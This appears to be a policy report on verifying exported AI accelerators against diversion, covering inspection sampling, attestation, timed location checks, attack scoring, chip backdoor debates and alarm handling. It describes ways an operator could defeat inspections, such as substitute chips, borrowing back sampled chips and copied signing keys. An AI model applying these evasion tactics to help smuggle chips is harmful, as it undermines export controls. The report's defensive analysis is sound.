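An inspector doesn't need to examine every accelerator to find out that some are missing. If a share *m* of the fleet is missing, a chip chosen at random is present with probability 1 − *m*. The chance that all *n* chosen chips are present is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 100 of 10,000 accelerators missing, *m* is 1%. A random sample of 300 then has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of including at least one missing accelerator. This formula allows the same chip to be picked twice. An inspector wouldn't check a chip twice, which raises the chance slightly, to 95.3%.

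| Chips missing from 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula overstates the sample needed to detect small losses because it ignores the limited size of the fleet. When fleet size is taken into account, a sample of about 2,600 gives a 95% chance of detecting that ten chips are missing. Even so, sampling is clearly better suited to detecting bulk diversion than small losses.

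The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every missing chip. If the operator has put substitutes in their place and the inspector recognises a share *r* of them, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − *m* × *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Other tricks attack the randomness of the sample:

| What happens when 100 chips are missing | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| The inspector checks 300 random chips and recognises every substitute | 95% |
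| The inspector recognises half the substitutes | 78% |
| The inspector recognises one substitute in ten | 26% |
| The operator closes a hall of 2,000 chips, to which 80 of the missing ones belong | 53% |
| The operator learns the list early enough to bring back the chosen chips | 0% |

Advance notice of the list is so damaging because a smuggler then needs to borrow back only the missing chips in the sample, on average three out of 300, instead of all 100. Mail-in inspections are especially vulnerable because the operator has to know which chips to send. On a visit, the inspector should draw the list after entering the building and allow, for example, an hour to reach each server. Notice of the visit alone is less harmful, but it could give an operator with a nearby buyer time to bring all the missing chips back for a day.

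The inspector should also spread the sample across as many servers as possible, even if that means checking just one accelerator in each. Smugglers often take whole servers, so a sample concentrated in a few servers is more likely to miss the theft. Three hundred accelerators chosen at random would be spread over about 270 servers. Checking all eight accelerators in 38 servers would take less effort and cover 304 accelerators, but if 13 servers have been replaced with dummies, a random choice of 38 has only about a 33% chance of including one of them.

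Inspections need rules, set before the visit, for closed halls and for chips reported as "away for repair". If the operator can't produce a listed chip, the inspector should count it as missing until somebody proves otherwise. If the operator has several sites, inspectors should visit them on the same day and check each chip's unique identity, so that the operator can't show the same chips twice.

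Sampling can meet the example's target of flagging 90% of missing chips only if finding even one missing chip triggers a full count. At five minutes per accelerator, ten inspectors would need about ten working days to check all 10,000 by hand. If the accelerators can sign cryptographically, and each inspector can check eight at once in five minutes, the same team would need little more than a day. Ampere fleets would have to be checked by hand, so their operators should expect more inspectors and longer visits.

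## Testing a mechanism and handling its alarms

A regulator that approves a chip security mechanism will rely on its results for years, even though smugglers may control the machines that produce those results. The regulator should therefore pay someone to try to break the mechanism before approving it. It also needs to decide in advance what officials will do when a chip fails a check, because many of the chips that fail will be where they should be.

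### An approval procedure in six steps

The cheap steps come first, so a weak proposal fails before anyone pays for laboratory time.

1. Check the stated claim. The applicant writes down what a pass would show and what it depends on. "Prevents smuggling" is too vague to test. "A chip that signs a new number for the Singapore landmark within 7 ms is outside every destination of concern, provided its key has never left the chip" is testable, and the condition at the end is an obvious place to attack. The applicant also has to accept the agency's error rates, since the Act sets none.
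2. Review the design and source code. Reviewers need the circuit design, the firmware source, the tools that compile it and the factory's procedure for creating keys. They should compile the firmware themselves and compare the result with what the chips run.
3. Test production chips. The agency buys them from ordinary stock so that the maker can't hand-pick them. It measures signing times and failure rates for each model and firmware version. About 3,000 checks in a row without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1% per check.
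4. Commission an independent attack team with a fixed budget. The agency should choose and pay the team, and give it full physical access. Its task is to make a chip in another city pass the location check. With $1 million and six months, the team would have a tenth of the money that the operator in the example can spend, so it should also get the design documents and source code.
5. Run a pilot on a live fleet. At the permitted 12 false alarms a year, a fleet would average three in three months, and would have only a 5% chance of none. Three months without a false alarm is therefore good evidence that the fleet can stay within the limit. During the pilot, the agency and a cooperating operator should also disconnect 100 chips without telling the verifier's staff, who should flag at least 90 of them within 14 days.
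6. Set the conditions for withdrawing approval. These could include an attack that costs less than an agreed amount per chip, a leaked signing key, new firmware that nobody has reviewed, or too many false alarms.

If the attack team fails, the agency learns only that this team couldn't break the mechanism with $1 million. If the team succeeds, the most useful figure in its report is the cost of attacking each additional chip.

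Chips that have already been exported remain abroad after the agency withdraws approval of their mechanism. The agency could stop accepting the mechanism for new licences on the same day, but the operator of the example fleet would need perhaps 30 days to replace it with inspections. Without a fallback such as inspections, officials might hesitate to withdraw approval even from a mechanism they knew was broken.

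### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as payment cards. For chips, evaluators can use the scoring rules in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which give harder attacks higher scores. Evaluators award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to chips that an attack needs, and more points if it relies on special test samples.

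Evaluators score each attack twice, once for developing it and once for repeating it on another chip from written instructions. Suppose a laboratory works out an accelerator's signing key by recording its power use:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
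| Knowledge | Documents under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000–200,000) | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 15 | | 10 |

The total of 25 means that the chip resists attackers with "moderate" potential, provided no easier attack exists. A "high" rating requires at least 31 points, and a chip that scores 15 or less gets no rating. If all the chips shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip would need no further work to attack the others. Evaluators would award no points for repeating the attack, and the chip would drop from moderate to no rating.

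The total can still mislead an export regulator, because it combines the cost of the first attack with the cost of every later one. Suppose this attack costs $600,000 to develop and $4,000 per chip to repeat. At the assumed profit of $10,000 per diverted chip, it pays for itself after 100 chips. An operator who diverted 1,000 would clear $5.4 million, so a moderate rating would not mean that the mechanism deters him. The agency should ask the attack team for both costs in dollars and use the score mainly to compare products.

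The rules also assume a different kind of attacker. An attack counts as impractical if repeating it takes 500 chips, or fewer for products made in small numbers, but the operator in the example already has 10,000. Under the guidance, a laboratory tests a new chip for about three person-months, but the operator can work on it for longer. An accelerator is also far more complicated than a payment card.

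A fully public design earns no points for inside knowledge, which would lower the score in the table to 23, one band down. This is a poor reason to prefer a secret design, because Rohlf (2024), in a critical essay on hardware controls for AI, expects that a state could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, however well the maker has disguised the code.

*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is a better guide for a tamper-protected enclosure. Its rules add points if the attacker needs long periods of access during which somebody might notice. The operator in the example would score zero on this because he controls the building. Surprise visits and cameras that he can't switch off would raise the score without any change to the enclosure.

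Scores also go out of date. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists AI agents as a new topic in working-group slides on how to rate software attacks. If an agent can do in a day what took an expert a month, an old score overstates the effort an attack takes, so repeating the attack test every year would be sensible.

### What a S.A.F.E. review and Caliptra establish

Large data-centre companies used to commission private audits of the components they bought, so smaller customers rarely saw the results. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.). Under it, a vendor hires an approved outside company to review its firmware, and customers can use the published result.

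Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the reviewer's side. The reviewer first writes or checks a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. The review can then cover up to three scopes. In scope 1, reviewers look for flaws in a single component, including its source code. In scope 2, they examine how components interact. In one device, they found an unclear boundary that left the main system and a new trusted execution environment open to attack from each other. Scope 3 adds physical attacks. In one such test, the reviewers soon showed that disturbing a processor could plausibly let an attacker bypass its secure boot.

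The vendor fixes what it can, the reviewer retests, and the vendor may then publish a short report. IOActive, which sells these reviews, says in *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* that the report identifies the exact firmware by its hash and gives a score for each finding. Physical findings can be scored with the Joint Interpretation Library's points.

A published S.A.F.E. report is good evidence that competent outsiders examined that version of the firmware. But the review has no pass mark, and only the vendor can release the report. If a product has no published report, an outsider can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the vendor kept a bad result private. The public report is also much shorter than the one the vendor receives. An agency should require Scope 3, get the full report directly from the reviewer, and ask for another review whenever the firmware changes.

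The programme also began without a list of requirements for devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard from January 2026 that sets requirements for each type of device. Neither a S.A.F.E. report nor the new standard shows that a chip is outside China, so the agency would still have to test the location claim separately.

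Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. NCC Group, a security company and approved S.A.F.E. reviewer, audited Caliptra's permanent code, its first updatable code and the firmware that runs afterwards.

The audit doesn't cover everything a chip maker does with Caliptra. The maker could alter the design, leak keys at the factory, or connect the block in a way that lets the rest of the chip start without it. Reviewers need to examine the finished accelerator to find these mistakes. Caliptra is a circuit, so an update can't add it to the accelerators in the example fleet.

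### Whether the mechanism hides a backdoor

A buyer may worry less about fake locations than about what else the mechanism can do, such as serve as a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips.

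Nvidia denied this at once, saying that its chips have no backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). The following week it published a longer argument in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Nobody appears to have published technical evidence of a hidden shutdown function in the H20. But Nvidia's denial can't prove that there isn't one, and most of its firmware is closed to outsiders.

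Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who gained control of it could disable every chip that had it. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the built-in access damaged users' trust.

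This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, and a leaked licence key would create the same danger. The argument is much weaker against a chip that only signs a random number so that somebody can time the reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to Nvidia that timing software could run through existing attestation channels in full view of the owner, and could not slow the chip, stop it or read a customer's data. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, needed new hardware, used secret algorithms and was designed to expose private messages.

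The distinction between reporting location and controlling a chip is sound, but the reply still leaves buyers with some reasons for concern. The group claims that the Act forbids kill switches, but it just doesn't require them. The group also quotes Nvidia's view that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. That description fits less well now that Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional maintenance tool. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the software was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

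Buyers also have to consider future laws. Representative Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill may never pass, but a firmware update could add a licence check to chips that now only report their location. It is therefore more reasonable for a buyer to worry about the next update than to claim that a shutdown function already exists.

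### What a suspicious buyer can check

Three measures would give a buyer better evidence than the maker's word:

| Measure | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Whether the published circuit contains a remote shutdown | Whether the factory made that circuit |
| Reproducible firmware | Whether the published source produces the released file | Whether the chip runs only that file, and what the next update will do |
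| Joint inspection | Whether the examined chips match the design | Whether the other chips do |

Firmware is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file as the maker. The buyer can then compare the file's hash with the hash in a chip's attestation report. But the chip produces that report itself, so a compromised root of trust could report the right hash while the chip runs different code. A skilled programmer could also disguise a backdoor in the published source as an ordinary mistake.

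In a joint inspection, the buyer and the exporter each choose some chips from the shipment, and both send experts to compare them with the design under a microscope. If the maker had put a backdoor into every chip, a thorough examination of one might reveal it. But if only 1% of the chips had the backdoor, the experts would have to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The examination would probably destroy those chips, which would cost about $9 million at $30,000 each.

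None of these measures can control which updates the maker will sign next year, perhaps under a government order. A contract can help by giving the operator the source code of each update 30 days in advance and the right to refuse new control functions. The regulator will want to limit that right, because an operator who can refuse updates can also keep a known flaw that helps him cheat.

### Nineteen alarms, about nine of them real

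A check that is right 99.9% of the time on honest chips can still produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the operator has diverted 10 of the 10,000 accelerators in the example fleet. The check detects 90% of diverted chips and wrongly fails 0.1% of the others:

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms

An official who picks one of these 19 alarms therefore has only about a 47% chance of finding a diverted chip, because chips that have not been diverted outnumber those that have by 999 to 1. About 90% of the alarms would be real if 100 chips had been diverted, and all would be false if none had. Daily checks at this rate would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year, roughly 300 times the fleet's limit.

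Retrying helps if the mistakes are independent. A chip that failed because of brief congestion will probably pass an hour later. But some faults last, and the third row of the table assumes that two of the ten honest chips have a broken connection and fail every retry. The last row assumes an inspector who recognises 95% of missing chips and wrongly reports 1% of present chips as missing.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
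|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Two failures in a row, all independent | 8.1 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two failures in a row, with two lasting faults | 8.1 | 2.0 | 80% |
| One failed check, then an inspector looks for the chip | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

Requiring two failures lowers detection from 90% to 81% in a single round, but repeating the round on later days raises the chance of catching a given diverted chip to above 99% after three days. This also assumes that the results are independent from one day to the next. If the check misses 10% of diverted chips because the operator has copied their keys, those chips will pass every time. An operator who can copy one key can probably copy many, so the main risk is that some smugglers defeat the check completely, rather than that one chip in ten slips through.

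Retries also help honest operators less when faults last a long time. If two chips are out of contact at any time and each fault lasts two weeks, about 52 chips a year will still be out of contact when the seven-day repair period ends, which exceeds the limit of 12. More retries over the same broken connection won't help, so the verifier needs evidence from another source, such as the manufacturer's confirmation that it has received the chip for repair.

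A second method works best on chips that have already failed the first. If an inspector checked the whole fleet and either method could raise an alarm on its own, the inspector's 1% error rate would add about 100 false alarms. Inspecting only the 19 suspicious chips adds no false alarms and removes nearly all the existing ones. The two methods should also fail for different reasons. A second landmark can correct for a slow internet route, but a copied key would fool both landmarks, while an inspector who opens the server could still find the substitute.

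An unusually high daily total of failures can also be a warning sign. If ten failures a day are normal and independent, 19 or more should occur by chance on only about three days a year. A few such days in a row would justify a visit even if no single chip looked suspicious. But one broken server silences eight chips, so real faults come in groups, and the verifier should learn the fleet's usual pattern during the pilot.

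### What to do when a chip goes silent

For the example fleet, the sequence below fits the 14-day limit:

| Time since the missed reply | Step | What can close the case |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The verifier retries and tries a second landmark | A valid, fast reply |
| Rest of the first day | It looks for a wider fault in the server, network or firmware, then contacts the operator | A valid reply after the fault ends |
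| Days 2–7 | The operator repairs or reconnects the chip, or returns it to the maker | A valid reply, or the maker's confirmation of the serial number |
| End of day 7 | The verifier raises an alarm, asks for live video and sends an inspector | Nothing yet |
| Days 8–13 | The inspector looks for the chip and checks a random sample of the others | The inspector finds and identifies the chip |
| Day 14 | The verifier reports the chip as unaccounted for and starts a full count | A later discovery, with an explanation |

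If hundreds of chips stop responding together and the operator has announced no outage, officials can ask for video the same day and shouldn't wait a week. After a real outage, every chip should have to respond within a day of the connection returning, because a smuggler could use the outage to remove some of them.

The final report should include the chip's serial number, its last valid reply, the later attempts to reach it, the operator's explanation and the inspector's findings. It should describe the chip as "unaccounted for" until there is evidence of diversion. The operator should also get the timing records and a chance to request a retest, since it could lose future shipments over a false accusation.

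It isn't yet clear who must send such a report, or when. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty on chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, whereas the 2025 drafts put that duty on licence holders. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assures buyers that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the 2026 wording could require a report without such evidence. Until Commerce writes the final rule, the supply contract should name who reports and set a deadline, so that the maker, the operator and the verifier don't each assume another has reported.

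## Choosing a combination for chips already in service

No single option meets the example fleet's requirement, so the regulator has to combine several. In the table, M marks a measurement, E a published estimate, and J a judgement, including calculations based on the example's assumed prices. Columns without marks contain only judgements.

| Option | What it proves | Attacker it resists | Installed chips? | Time to deploy | Cost per chip | Speed lost | Repairable? | How it fails |
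|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Which chips the owner reports | Careless owner | Yes | Days to weeks (J) | A few dollars of labour (J) | Under 1% of the server's processor time (E) | Yes | Owner edits the reports |
| Firmware attestation | Which chip signed, and its firmware | Covert owner who can't copy keys | Blackwell; Hopper with extra tools; not Ampere | Weeks on Blackwell, months on Hopper (J) | Under $10 (J) | Near zero with confidential mode off (J); up to 13% with it on, 39% if untuned (M) | Yes, except a copied factory key | A copied key signs for an absent chip |
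| Timed replies | Greatest distance from a landmark | Covert owner who can't copy keys | Same chips as attestation | 6–12 months with testing (J) | $25 a year (E) | Near zero (J) | Yes | Copied key; slow routes prove nothing |
| Firmware licence | Somebody has renewed permission to run | Buyer of smuggled chips; delays a state | Only if the owner installs it | 12 months (E) | Unknown | Near zero until a permit ends (J) | Yes, if owners update | One flaw unlocks every chip; an outage stops honest ones |
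| New silicon | Stronger identity, use or permission | Covert owner; perhaps a state | No | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 to spread (E) | $150 for off-switches (E) | Unknown | Rarely | A design flaw stays in every chip |
| Retrofit enclosure | Nobody has opened it | Covert owner; delays a state | In principle | 2–3 years (E) | Perhaps $1,500 (J) | Unknown | By a visit | False triggers erase keys |
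| Inspection | The chosen chips are present | Covert owner, if visits are a surprise | Yes | Weeks (J) | $20 a year for four visits, $130 for 26 (J) | Near zero (J) | Yes | Owner borrows chips back; a state locks the door |

The only measurements in the table are Asad and Grunseid's speed tests, which covered one server. The $1,500 for an enclosure is Petrie and Aarne's guess at what data centres would accept, not a price. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats cost, operational impact and lead time as open questions, and adds that mechanisms have to suit different chip designs and network layouts. A figure from one fleet may therefore not hold for another.

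Timed replies and enclosures are useful only if somebody checks the chips' signatures. Inspection is the only option that works without any of the others, so it is the natural fallback when one of them fails.

### When the operator cheats in secret

In the first case, all 10,000 accelerators are Blackwell chips, and the operator wants to sell some of them without losing his supply. The regulator can meet most of the requirement with host software, firmware attestation, daily timed replies and about four surprise inspections a year. The regulator also needs its own list of serial numbers from the shipping records.

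| Requirement | What meets it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip outside destinations of concern | Timed replies within 7 ms | Copied keys |
| Reply from the listed chip, with approved firmware | Attestation, checked against the list | Flaws in closed firmware |
| Never disables a chip | No licences or off-switches | Diverted chips keep working |
| 90% of missing chips flagged, if 100 or more are gone | Timed replies, then a full count after a confirmed loss | Substitutes that an inspector doesn't recognise |
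| Notice within 14 days | Daily checks, with an alarm after seven days | About three months between visits if keys are copied |
| At most 12 false alarms a year | One alarm per server, and the maker's confirmation of repairs | Only a pilot can show the real rate |
| No models, training data or details of customers' work | Only the inventory, address and signatures leave the site | The operator has to change the default settings |

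Location verification is more than precise enough for this site. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and the nearest destination of concern is about 1,100 km from the Singapore landmark.

The combination is also fairly cheap. Fleet Intelligence is free. Timing would cost about $250,000 a year if the system's full cost fell on this fleet, and four inspections at $50,000 each would add $200,000. Another $50,000 for staff to chase missing replies brings the total to $500,000 a year, or $50 per chip. Over four years, that is less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Meeting the 14-day limit with inspections alone would cost $1.3 million a year.

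The serious gap is an operator who copies the chips' keys. Timing then reveals nothing, and the regulator depends on its inspectors. If 100 chips are missing and each visit covers 300 random chips, an inspector who recognises half the substitutes has a 78% chance of finding one. Over four independent visits the chance is

1 − 0.22<sup>4</sup> ≈ 99.8%

An inspector who recognises only one substitute in ten has a 26% chance of catching one per visit and about a 70% chance over the year. The yearly figure is too high, because a forgery that fools one inspector will probably fool the next.

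Copied keys therefore defeat the 14-day limit, but deterrence may still work. The operator would make about $1 million from 100 chips, less the cost of copying the keys, and would lose $100 million if discovered. A 70% chance of discovery is far higher than needed to make copying unprofitable on average. However, deterrence only works if the operator can't predict the visits. Rehman points out that the Act provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so the licence itself should give inspectors the right to arrive unannounced.

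On Hopper, the same combination works only if attestation doesn't need confidential-computing mode or customers can accept the slowdown. For an Ampere fleet, the regulator has to rely on inspectors who check chips by hand every two weeks, which costs at least $130 per chip per year.

No version of this combination shows who rents the accelerators. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address that problem separately. They took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Nvidia has said it will apply the rules worldwide.

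### When a hostile state owns the site

Suppose the host country's government seizes the data centre. The chips haven't moved, so the landmark in Singapore still gets valid replies within 4 ms, and every location check passes while the state uses all 10,000 accelerators for its own purposes. If the state disconnects them instead, the regulator learns of the seizure the same day but can't do anything about it.

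The requirement is therefore wrong for this attacker. The regulator has to replace "outside every destination of concern" with "unusable without permission" and drop the rule against disabling chips. Of the options for chips already in service, only a firmware licence comes close to meeting the new requirement, and the owner must have installed it before the seizure.

Even a licence that nobody can break leaves the state with the time remaining on existing permits. With 90-day permits that the regulator renews 14 days early, a chip has between 14 and 104 days left at any moment, or 59 on average. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the fleet could perform this much work after the last renewal:

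| Permit and renewal lead | Average time left | Operations by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, renewed 14 days early | 59 days | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days, renewed 14 days early | 29 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7 days, renewed 2 days early | 5.5 days | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The amounts in the first two rows are enough for a training run at or above the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Weekly permits reduce the amount by a factor of ten, but honest customers' chips would begin to stop working if an outage lasted more than two days. Each chip would also use up its spare fuse bits much sooner.

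An expired licence can slow a chip rather than stop it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's version, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to Intel's practice of selling processor features that customers unlock later. Ten thousand accelerators at 1% would give the state the equivalent of 100. That is a small loss for the regulator, and for an honest operator whose renewal goes missing, the slowdown is much less severe than a complete shutdown.

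A state could probably break the licence, though. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a firmware off-switch as the fastest hardware-backed version to deploy, but says that a sophisticated physical attack could target its single points of failure. Suppose that an attack costs $50 million to develop and $1,000 per chip to repeat. Unlocking the fleet of 10,000 chips would then cost $60 million, a fifth of the $300 million that the chips cost new. The state might also be able to reuse the attack on the next fleet it seizes, without paying to develop it again.

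Enclosures don't close this gap. The state can take its time opening them, and the accelerators will still compute after the sensors erase the signing keys. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened would be stronger, but no published test shows that one would work against a state laboratory.

So no combination of mechanisms for installed chips meets the requirement against an openly hostile state. The regulator's most effective decision is how many accelerators to license for export to that country. After export, it can ask the maker to withhold spare parts, but at a 5% annual failure rate the fleet would shrink only slowly.

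A state might fear discovery because it has signed an agreement or wants another shipment. Ansari compares the right standard for such a state to nuclear inspection, which aims to ensure that an attack leaves evidence. The covert combination could meet that standard if inspectors visited more often, but the regulator should assume that the state can copy keys, and give much more weight to the inspectors than to the timing.

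### What to deploy within one, three and five years

| By the end of | Against a covert operator | Where a seizure is a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | List, software, signed identities, a full count with seals, then timed replies once they pass an attack test | Limit the number of chips; build and test a firmware licence if the law allows one |
| 2029 | Routine timing and surprise visits; enclosures only if one has survived full load and an attack | Install the licence before chips leave the factory |
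| 2031 | Replacement chips with better-protected keys; retired chips stay on the list | Use chips with off-switches if independent tests support them |

The full count comes first because seals and photographs reveal only changes made after they are in place. Timing checks come later in the first year because an attack team needs about six months. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, this schedule just meets its one-year deadline. Rehman notes that the Act's deadlines set only the latest dates, so Commerce can require the list and the inspections sooner.

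Enclosures may not arrive by 2029. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay about flexHEGs, describes about $4 million in charitable funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. It adds that the devices were not ready and that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. The funding is well below the low end of Petrie and Aarne's cost estimate for a full programme.

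The last row depends heavily on when chip makers start. If they began in January 2027 and development took between 18 months and four years, the new features would ship between mid-2028 and early 2031. If the number of installed chips doubled every year, between half and 91% of them would have the features by the end of 2031. If the makers waited for a mandate in December 2030, none would have them by then. The operator in the example, who might replace his fleet at the end of 2029, would benefit from a January 2027 start only if development took less than three years.

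### Why CNAS would start with a licence

CNAS proposed a different order in January 2024. Firmware updates would first give exported chips an early operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. Tamper-evident chips would follow, for places where officials can occasionally inspect the hardware. Later generations would move towards tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections.

The main difference is the firmware licence, which CNAS puts first and the example leaves out. CNAS meant it as an extra precaution for exports already planned to countries with a high risk of diversion. The maker can install it before those chips ship, but adding a licence to a fleet already in service requires the owner's cooperation. CNAS also says that on-chip mechanisms need ownership records and some form of inspection to support them, so it makes sense to set those up first for the example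 fleet.

CNAS estimated that leading firms could reach adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. If they had started when the report appeared, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. The first date passed more than a year ago, and no chip maker appears to have announced a product that meets this standard. This doesn't refute the estimate, since it assumed a dedicated effort that may never have begun. But a regulator should count from the day a company commits engineers to the work rather than from the report's publication.

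CNAS's recommendations on testing match the example. CNAS wants Commerce to grant licences for successively riskier destinations as the mechanisms prove reliable. It also wants official attack teams and a public prize for anyone who finds flaws in today's chips. The prize looks like good value because it could start at once and the results would improve almost every estimate in the comparison table.

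### How the 2026 taxonomy reached its ratings

Ansari's paper of April 2026 gives a second check on the choice. He collected proposals for governing AI hardware from literature published between 2022 and 2026, merged those that overlapped into 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-point scale. The scale is a simplified version of technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an idea is to a working product:

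- currently deployable: a production system or functional prototype exists;
- near-term: it needs engineering but no fundamental research;
- requires R&D: it is plausible but has no working prototype;
- speculative: nobody has a clear way to build it.

Each rating reflects the most advanced state that Ansari found in public documents. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own assessment. He did not survey experts or test any hardware, and he repeats other people's cost and development time figures without verifying them.

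| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Place in the choice above |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | From the first month |
| Timed replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance | Within a year, after testing |
| Attestation and renewable licences | Near-term on commercial security features; requires R&D against states | Attestation now; a licence only where seizure is a risk |
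| FlexHEG enclosures | Requires R&D | After a successful attack test |
| Embedded off-switches and protected counters | Requires R&D | Later generations |
| Link limits in the chip | Speculative | Left out |

The covert combination uses only mechanisms from the first two ratings, while protection against a hostile state depends on mechanisms from the third. This agreement between Ansari and the example is weaker support than it looks, because both draw on many of the same proposals by CNAS, IAPS and Petrie. If those proposals are too optimistic, Ansari and the example will be too optimistic as well.

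Some of the ratings are also open to challenge. Ansari puts trusted execution environments for checking AI workloads under "requires R&D", partly because Nvidia's version did not support jobs on several GPUs, according to a 2024 source. Asad and Grunseid have since run such jobs on eight B200s, so that obstacle has at least shrunk. The rating for inspection, by contrast, seems too optimistic. Inspection is "currently deployable" in the sense that it needs no new technology, but inspecting a hundred fleets four times a year would take 400 visits, and the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need only ten more staff for the whole Act.

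Ansari advises governments to fund research into the mechanisms in the last two groups rather than pass rules that depend on them as if they already existed. The Act largely follows this advice by limiting the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Ansari also warns that the research can't be delayed for long. Mandates work because a few companies in a few countries make all the leading chips, and he estimates that this leverage will end between 2032 and 2036. If makers started in January 2027, CNAS's estimates would put new mechanisms into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035, which would be too late in Ansari's pessimistic case.

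### Whether the job needs new hardware

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that software or firmware may serve many of the purposes people give for hardware mechanisms.

On Hopper and Blackwell chips, firmware can support four of the six claims from the start of the design process: which chip this is, which country it is in, what firmware it runs, and whether it has a licence to run. It is poor at showing how much a chip has computed, and it can't show whether anyone has opened the chip. Heim's argument therefore holds for most of what an export regulator wants, and the covert combination contains no new silicon.

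Security measures described as "software or firmware" vary in how easy they are to fake. A host program that reads out a serial number is easy to fake, while a signed reply is hard to fake only because the factory put a private key in the silicon. Ampere fleets lack suitable hardware, so they can't use the firmware route. Recent chips can, because they already have the hardware, which was originally added to protect cloud customers' data.

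The argument is weakest against a hostile state, which a firmware licence delays by weeks or months. A regulator who takes that threat seriously has to support new silicon or export fewer chips. A regulator who worries mainly about smuggling can accept Heim's point and spend the money on landmarks, attack tests and air travel.

### Whether a mandate drives buyers away

The commercial objection is that buyers who dislike American tracking will choose chips from another country. American companies would then lose sales, and Washington would lose the leverage that makes any mandate possible. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that the Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting obligations.

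Cost alone is unlikely to change many orders, because at $50 per chip per year the covert combination adds less to the price of an accelerator than an ordinary discount takes off. Distrust is a greater concern. China's regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20 before any law required tracking. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist mechanisms that give a few producing states control over their infrastructure. That fear applies far more to licences and off-switches than to a timed reply, but buyers may not trust that the controls will stay limited to timed replies.

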